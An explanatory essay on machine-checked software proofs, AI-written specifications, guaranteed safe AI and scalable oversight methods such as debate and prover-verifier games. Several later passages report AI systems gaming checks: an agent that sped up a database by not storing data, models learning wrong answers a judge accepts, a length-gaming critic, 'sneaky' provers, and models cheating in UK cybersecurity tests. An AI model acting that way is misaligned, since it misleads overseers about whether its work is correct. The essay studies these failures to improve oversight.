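Once a program has been proved to meet its specification, people no longer have to search the program for wrong answers, though they still have to check the specification for gaps. This is worthwhile when the specification is two lines long and the program is thousands. The same problem arises in Lean, which can accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem.

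Even the full sorting specification sets no limit on running time. A program could meet it by trying every possible order until it finds the right one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so at a billion orders per second the search could take 77 years.

### Do verified programs fail less often?

Compilers provide some of the best evidence. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

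One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. Yang and colleagues also found bugs in CompCert, but in parts the proof did not cover. Six were in the unverified front end, which prepares the C code for the verified part. In one case, the compiled program evaluated −1 ≤ x as false, although x could only be 0 or 1.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of PowerPC processors, which left out the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction. The proof was still valid for the processor as described. The program that processes CompCert's output caught the mistake.

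In all the other compilers, Csmith found bugs in the middle end, which rearranges code to make it faster. It found none in CompCert's verified middle end, though Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time looking for them. CompCert also does less optimizing than its larger rivals, which leaves fewer places for bugs. But that doesn't easily explain why the bugs Csmith did find in CompCert were in the parts without proofs, since Csmith was designed mainly to test the middle end.

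Heavy testing can bring unverified software close to this standard. John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and found no wrong code. GCC, an ordinary compiler, produced wrong code once in the first million and never in the second. Csmith had already helped developers find and fix the kinds of bugs it can detect, but a proof also covers programs that Csmith would never generate.

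The compiler tests are also a counterexample to Knight and Leveson's result about shared mistakes. Yang's team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, perhaps because compilers differ so much internally.

Another well-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls what other programs may do. (It is unrelated to the kernels of proof assistants.) *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the machine-checked proof that its code, about 8,700 lines of C, behaves exactly as specified for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code.

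The original seL4 proof, from 2009, explicitly assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. Yang's team, which had just found faults in every C compiler it tested, pointed out that a faulty compiler could undermine the proof. Because the assumptions were stated, people knew where to look for problems. They could remove the assumption about the compiler by using a verified one, provided that both proofs interpret C in the same way.

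### What AI has verified so far

Few projects can commit 20 person-years of work. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would change this, because it does not matter if a model writes nonsense as long as a checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. He expected writing the specification to become the main difficulty.

Success rates were modest at the time. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave AI models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. A task counted as solved if any of the models solved it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the best single model's rates as 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean.

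By June 2026, the system in *AxDafny* (2026) could verify 92.7% of an older set of 782 existing Dafny programs, for which the AI only had to supply hints for the proof. On the harder task of writing programs from scratch for 100 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty, it produced verified programs for 52. Only 6 of the 52 passed the contest's own tests. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory, but none failed by giving a wrong answer. Some of the slowness may come from translating the programs into Python for the tests. Still, as in the sorting problem, the specifications covered the programs' answers but not their running time.

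A much larger project followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct.

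EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that a program started at any of 239 entry points, with less than 64 megabytes of input, will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not show that the libraries produce correct output, so an image library that turned every photograph black could still pass.

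In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from properties that belong to a particular program. Experts can state a universal property, such as never misusing memory, once and apply it everywhere, which helps explain why Claude could cover so many libraries. A program-specific property, such as a rule that every voter can vote only once, has to be written down by somebody who knows what the program is for.

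Some properties specific to one program can still be stated briefly. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a compression program with a Lean proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that leaves the data unchanged would also have this property, so someone still has to check that the program makes the data smaller.

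### When AI writes the specification too

People could ask an AI system to write the specification as well as the program and the proof. The checker would then confirm that the proof shows the program meets the specification, but both the specification and the program might differ from what the person wanted.

Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. An AI translator was given a false claim to translate into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A faithful translation would have been impossible to prove, but the translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. They also cite an agent whose formal statements compiled in Lean 89.5% of the time but were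 faithful only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, so they have a commercial interest in the difficulty of specifications, but anyone can check the example.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found similar gaps in specifications for programs. One contest problem asks for the rectangle with the smallest value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that required a valid rectangle but not the smallest value. A 2-by-2 square scores 8²/4 = 16 and a 1-by-4 rectangle scores 10²/4 = 25, but a program could return the 1-by-4 rectangle when the square was available and still pass.

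A model can write a worse specification when it is shown the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on programs that contained mistakes. The models wrote a well-formed specification that matched the original requirement for only about a quarter of these programs. When a specification wrongly let a faulty program pass, it was usually because the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, rather than because the specification was too weak. This is a good reason to settle the specification before anyone writes the code.

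People can test a specification much as they test a program. For the list 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification should accept the output 1, 2, 3 and reject an empty list. *VerusEval* (2026) tests specifications with correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 programs, and four still had mistakes after ordinary testing. When the researchers added examples that the specification ought to reject, the model corrected all four. Such tests take little effort, but they only catch gaps that somebody has thought to test for.

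A proof about software also needs a formal model of the system the software runs on. The security company Trail of Bits spent six months preparing to review the Miden virtual machine, a simulated computer for cryptographic transactions. In *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, Dahlgren (2026) explains that AI agents built several tools from scratch, including a Lean model of how the machine carries out instructions. The Lean work produced 95 machine-checked proofs covering a large part of Miden's core library. The tools also helped expose faults, including a missing check that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money.

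The 95 proofs are about the Lean model. If the model handles an instruction differently from the real machine, proofs that use that instruction may not apply to the real code. This is a serious risk with models written by AI. Tolmach and Klaus report a benchmark in which AI-written models of existing software scored almost 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the code. When asked to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, Claude essentially returned the general method from a research paper's appendix. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the original software on the same random inputs and comparing the results, as Yang's team did with compilers.

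### Bugs that no general test can find

A crash is a failure in almost any program, so a tool can look for crashes without knowing what the program is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, which are harder to find. A logic bug breaks an implicit rule about how particular software should behave, and it rarely causes a failure that automatic tools detect. Lorica mentions an AI agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed its tests, presumably because nobody had thought to test whether it stored the data.

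Anthropic tried four ways of finding logic bugs with AI. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results on 21 bugs that developers had already fixed. When Claude reviewed the code, it found 11. When it tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct and treated each failure as a possible sign of a bug, it found 8. The proof method found all 21 once the researchers told Claude which rules the code should satisfy.

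The increase from 8 to 21 suggests that working out what the code should do was harder for Claude than finding where it went wrong. But the researchers already knew which bugs they were looking for, so the rules they supplied may have pointed toward those bugs.

Some of the new bugs were in programs that check other programs. The Rust compiler is supposed to reject ordinary code that could read memory after the program has released it, but Claude found a five-line example that the compiler had been accepting for more than seven years. Claude also found over 100 soundness bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the operating system. Unlike some newer Lean kernels, neither checker had a complete proof of correctness.

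Sometimes only the people responsible for a program can say what it should do. An AI agent that Maaz and colleagues built reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter returned days that were not Sundays. This looked like a clear mistake, but the maintainers replied that it was intended, because the function was using the older Julian calendar.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of checking to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three parts:

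- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Take, as a simple example, a warehouse robot with the specification that its moving arm must never touch a person. In the world model, people move at no more than 2 meters per second and the arm stops within half a second of a signal. A person can cover at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 meter in that time, so the verifier can prove that the arm is safe if it starts to brake whenever someone comes within 1 meter of the area it can reach. The proof does not depend on how the AI system chooses the arm's movements, but it does not cover someone who runs at 4 meters per second.

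Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for powerful AI. Testers can miss failures, as when users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. A system might also recognize a test and behave well only during it. They draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system as well as testing it, though bridge engineers also rely on wide safety margins and inspections.

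One objection is that nobody can state physical and social harms exactly. Rules against manipulating people or damaging a community are harder to formalize than a rule against touching people. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "causing" are hard to define in general. They reply that theoretical definitions exist, that people can define harm for one setting at a time, and that a system could use several specifications at once or learn a range of them.

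Defining harm for one setting works well for the robot arm, but it doesn't provide a general guarantee. Using several specifications helps only if they don't all omit the same thing, and they are likely to if an AI system learns them from the same data. Dalrymple and colleagues list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the reasons to fear advanced AI. Their proposal makes that gap easier to inspect, but people still have to close it.

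World models may also be wrong, but they only have to include the effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, overestimate the range of what could happen. The warehouse model, for example, could allow for people running at 10 meters per second. The arm would then have to brake whenever someone came within 5 meters, so in a busy warehouse it would hardly move. Cautious assumptions make a proof more reliable but limit what the system can usefully do.

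The cost of a wrong model is easy to underestimate. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is at most 0.1% if the world model is right, and experts think there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important. In the worst case, the total risk is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. A tighter proof would barely reduce this, because nearly all the risk comes from the model. The problem could be worse with a very capable AI system, which might find actions whose effects the model leaves out, much as the adversary found positions that KataGo misjudged.

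Dalrymple and colleagues answer that tests also depend on strong assumptions, chiefly that the system will meet conditions like those in the tests. This seems right, and a written model gives critics something specific to dispute. But these points support using proofs alongside tests more strongly than they support treating a proof as a guarantee about the world.

Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries already have the same three parts on a small scale: a world model that describes a processor and an operating system, a specification that rules out crashes, and a checker that confirms the proof. But people designed processors and wrote manuals for them, and nobody has a comparable description of a hospital or an economy.

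### What people can check this way today

How far machine checking helps depends mostly on how completely people can describe the result they want:

| Kind of AI output | What a formal check can establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of a theorem | The conclusion follows | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| A program with a short, complete specification, such as sorting | The output is right for every permitted input | Speed, and any assumptions about the compiler and hardware |
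| A program checked only for crashes and memory errors | These failures cannot happen in the modeled environment | Whether the program does its job |
| Software for a business or an election | It follows the rules that people have written down | Whether any rules are missing or wrong |
| Control of a machine in a restricted space | It stays safe within stated limits | Whether the real surroundings stay within those limits |
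| Medical advice, a research plan or a policy proposal | At most, some of the calculations are right | Almost everything else |

Most commercial software has some parts that people can specify exactly and others that they cannot. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft Research that handles both. A team first agrees on what the software should do. AI agents then write the code, Verus checks proofs where proofs are possible, and tests cover the rest. This lets people spend less time reading code and more time deciding what it should do.

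For work like that in the last row of the table, people would need a way to recognize a good answer before they could formalize one. Researchers have proposed other methods for these tasks, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

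## What can stand in for a checker when the task cannot be stated exactly?

Suppose a city government asks an AI system whether to charge drivers for entering the city center. A program can check the arithmetic in the answer, but nobody can write an exact specification of good traffic advice. The officials may also know far less about the research than the system does. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI work that people could not judge without help.

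The officials could still look at how the system's earlier advice turned out, or ask a second AI system. They could also have two systems argue the question, or insist on an explanation simple enough to check.

### Track records without a final score

Backgammon players can play out two moves thousands of times and compare the averages. A city either introduces the charge or doesn't, so no one can see how the other choice would have worked out. Traffic may change within weeks, but the effects on shops, rents and where people live could take ten years to appear, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model many times.

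Even when each result arrives quickly, a track record can take years to build. Suppose an adviser is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions. Over 100 questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 60% is two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. That is reasonable evidence of skill, but a city that faces five such decisions a year would need 20 years to collect it.

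Developers can instead test a model on tasks whose answers people already know. NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed records of past tests and found a problem it calls solution contamination, in which an AI agent solves a task with information it was not supposed to have and would not have in real use. A test on old policy decisions could have a similar problem if the model's training data included reports on how those decisions turned out.

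When nobody knows the answers, another model can grade the advice, but its grades are opinions, and even a long list of good ones is not a track record. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a judge model's own answers replace the correct ones. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Both errors matter to the city, but the second matters more because the city wants advice from a system that knows more than the grader.

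Track records are more useful for work that produces results soon, such as forecasts of next month's traffic. A model that keeps getting those forecasts right probably represents traffic well, but that doesn't show that its advice on what to build over the next 20 years is good. A track record also covers only situations that have come up. The Go program KataGo, for example, had been beating strong players for years before anyone steered it into the positions it misjudges.

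### A second opinion from a similar model

A second AI system can review the advice in minutes, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, just as Knight and Leveson's student programmers made the same mistakes as each other. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

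Models from the same company shared more mistakes. A city could avoid that by choosing a model from another company, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

Accurate models also agree often simply because they are usually right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on

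0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard way of correcting for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models would match on 82% of the questions with unrelated mistakes but actually match on 91%, they score (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Models with unrelated mistakes score 0. Goel's team refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, applied it to 130 models, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

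They also had nine models judge the answers of others. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the team controlled for those models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

Goel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models favored their own output. If the city asked a model to choose between a report the model wrote and a consultant's, the city might end up with the worse one.

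Asking more models may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which one AI judge had been confidently wrong. The middle verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them, and no panel clearly beat the best single judge. "Wrong" here means different from the reference label, so some of the 82 could reflect labeling errors. Officials can still use a second model to find disagreements and look more closely at those cases, but agreement between models is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

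### How debate is supposed to work

Models that share a blind spot may both miss a flaw, but a model may also fail to report a flaw it could have found because nothing in its training rewarded it for looking. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game that provides this reward. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

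"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise someone on a vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to find out how long an expedited passport takes, rather than compare everything about Alaska and Bali.

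Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers, which shows why a weak judge might be able to settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie below 50 and how many lie from 50 to 99. The correct counts are 15 and 10, so to reach 26 she must give a wrong count for at least one half. She says 15 and 11. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that in two as well. After at most seven splits, she is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to check that 91 = 7 × 13. For the numbers below one trillion, 40 splits are enough.

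In the general result, a judge who can only do quick calculations can check answers to problems in NP, the class of problems where a correct "yes" comes with a certificate that is quick to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. One example is whether Black can force a win from a given Go position when the number of turns is limited. Two perfect players can debate this by playing the game out, and a novice can count the score. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge may need to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript.

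Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The theorem requires debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is right about the final statement. A novice can count a Go score, but a city official may not be able to tell whether a study has properly allowed for fuel prices.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the debate about primes, Bob can always point to the false half because he can count the primes in it himself. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, and splits this into claims that it has no factor in one range, none in the next, and so on. Bob can quickly test the number and learn that it is not prime, so he knows that one of Alice's claims is false. But he may not have the computing power to find a factor, and without one he cannot tell which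 claim is false. Researchers call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, Bob can rate every range as slightly doubtful, and she cannot reliably show that any one rating is unreasonable. Bob wins on average, and he needs computing power roughly comparable to hers.

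The new rules also reject some good arguments. An honest Alice can win only with an argument whose conclusion would still hold if the probabilities of its parts changed slightly. A long mathematical proof fails this test, because one false step ruins it. A case for a traffic charge that draws on many studies could pass, so the method seems better suited to policy advice than to reasoning that Lean can check. An earlier version of the theorem about the method defined the condition wrongly, and three of the six authors later found and fixed the error.

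Those three and Brown-Cohen have since simplified the rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her. Ten such checks would catch her about 95% of the time.

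If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper could change the result, so Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, he can instead point out that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

The saving grows when the debaters divide the papers' own claims in the same way. If they divide each claim into 99 more, three levels of division produce almost a million statements at the bottom. If Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a false claim at each level, one debate reaches a false statement at least 1 time in 64, and 300 debates would almost certainly reach one. Li and colleagues also proved that no set of rules can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only for yes-or-no answers.

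Before any of this, the city has the hard part of getting everyone to agree on how the smaller claims settle the larger one. "Most correct papers support it" is a loose specification, and officials who accept it will get a wrong answer wherever most of the literature is wrong.

### What happened with actual judges

The best-known early success for debate came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they had not read. Two copies of an AI model that could see the story argued for the two answers. They could quote from it, and a program marked the quotations that were accurate. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. These were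 the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These are large gains, but the judges' main problem was that they had not seen the story, and the debaters could show them the relevant lines. City officials, by contrast, can usually get the studies but have trouble telling which ones are sound.

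In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges a whole programming problem or logic puzzle, along with a stronger model's answer. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference, and the judges mostly treated its criticism as one more opinion to summarize. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

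A city could copy this cheaply by asking for one critical review and checking each objection. But a program could confirm the answers to all the tasks, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to vaguer tasks.

An experiment with people more closely resembled policy advice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

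Guessing would have scored 50%, so debate mostly corrected people who started with false beliefs and left them a little better than chance. Groups did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when members cast weighted votes after the debate. Carro and colleagues also think the benefit carried over to related questions on the same subject, but the increase on those questions was not statistically significant.

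Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance. Other formats may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, while two stronger judges did slightly worse.

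Human judges are also open to influence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading presentation of an argument shifted people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not the side using it was right.

### Answers written to be checked

The officials could also ask the system to explain its advice clearly enough for them to notice a mistake. But ordinary training can make a model's explanations harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate.

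Kirchner and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, tried to prevent this with a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practiced two roles. In the "helpful" role, training rewarded correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In the "sneaky" role, it rewarded incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

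In the next round, the verifier also trained on the newest sneaky solutions, so it became harder to fool. The helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check, although people took no part in the training. By the end, people could check them about as well as they could before any training. Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, but the test that showed this had design flaws.

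The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had as much as the prover, or only a ten-thousandth as much, the solutions became hard to follow.

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner's team calls this loss the legibility tax, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. Kim and Lee avoided the loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. In their tests, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for the ordinary game. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

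An explanation of this kind works like a certificate. Readers can check it even if it doesn't describe how the model found its answer. Such explanations would suit the city well, but both teams trained their models on problems with known answers, and nobody has a large collection of correct traffic policies to train a verifier on.

### When training rewards approval

Players learned to trust engines such as AlphaZero, whose training rewarded winning games, whether or not people found the moves convincing. But developers train language models partly on ratings from people or other models. If a convincing wrong answer gets the same rating as a right one, training will encourage both.

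In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that selecting a single consultant's most persuasive arguments made judges less accurate. When there were two debaters, selecting each one's most persuasive arguments made judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on math problems and rewarded it according to how often a weaker model judged its answers correct. They used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy. Accuracy first rose to 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

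Kenton's team then added a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

Training also rewarded the critic for winning the judge's approval. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. They could see the problem because they knew the correct answers. A city without those answers would see only rising approval if its adviser had learned to please its judges.

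There is also evidence that AI systems sometimes break rules to complete a task. The solution contamination NIST found was one form of what it calls cheating by AI agents. People confirmed each case NIST reported, but its search tool may have missed others.

Britain's AI Security Institute counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute treats its results as lower limits because the AI monitor that reads the records may miss cases. All five models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

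A model that breaks the rules of a computer task might not also slant a policy report. But testers could count the violations because the tasks had explicit rules. Advice on a traffic charge has few such rules, so a similar shortcut, such as leaving out a study that weakens its case, would be much harder to detect.

One reply is that none of this should matter, because formal checking never assumed an honest prover. Lean's kernel is meant to reject an invalid step from either a careful mathematician or a program searching for a loophole. Kirchner and colleagues likewise define a sound verifier as one that rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind, including one trained to deceive it. Li and colleagues prove that their debate rules expose a false claim with overwhelming probability, whatever strategy Alice uses.

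The reply is right about proofs, apart from bugs in the checker. For advice, the difficulty moves to the judge, because the guarantee for debate assumes that people answer the last, smallest question correctly, and Liu's experiment shows that presentation can sway them. How far the officials can rely on a debate therefore depends on the question it ends on. They can open a study and check whether it counted weekend traffic. But if the debaters disagree about whether the charge is fair to people who cannot afford to live near their work, the debate may never reach a question whose answer anyone can look up.
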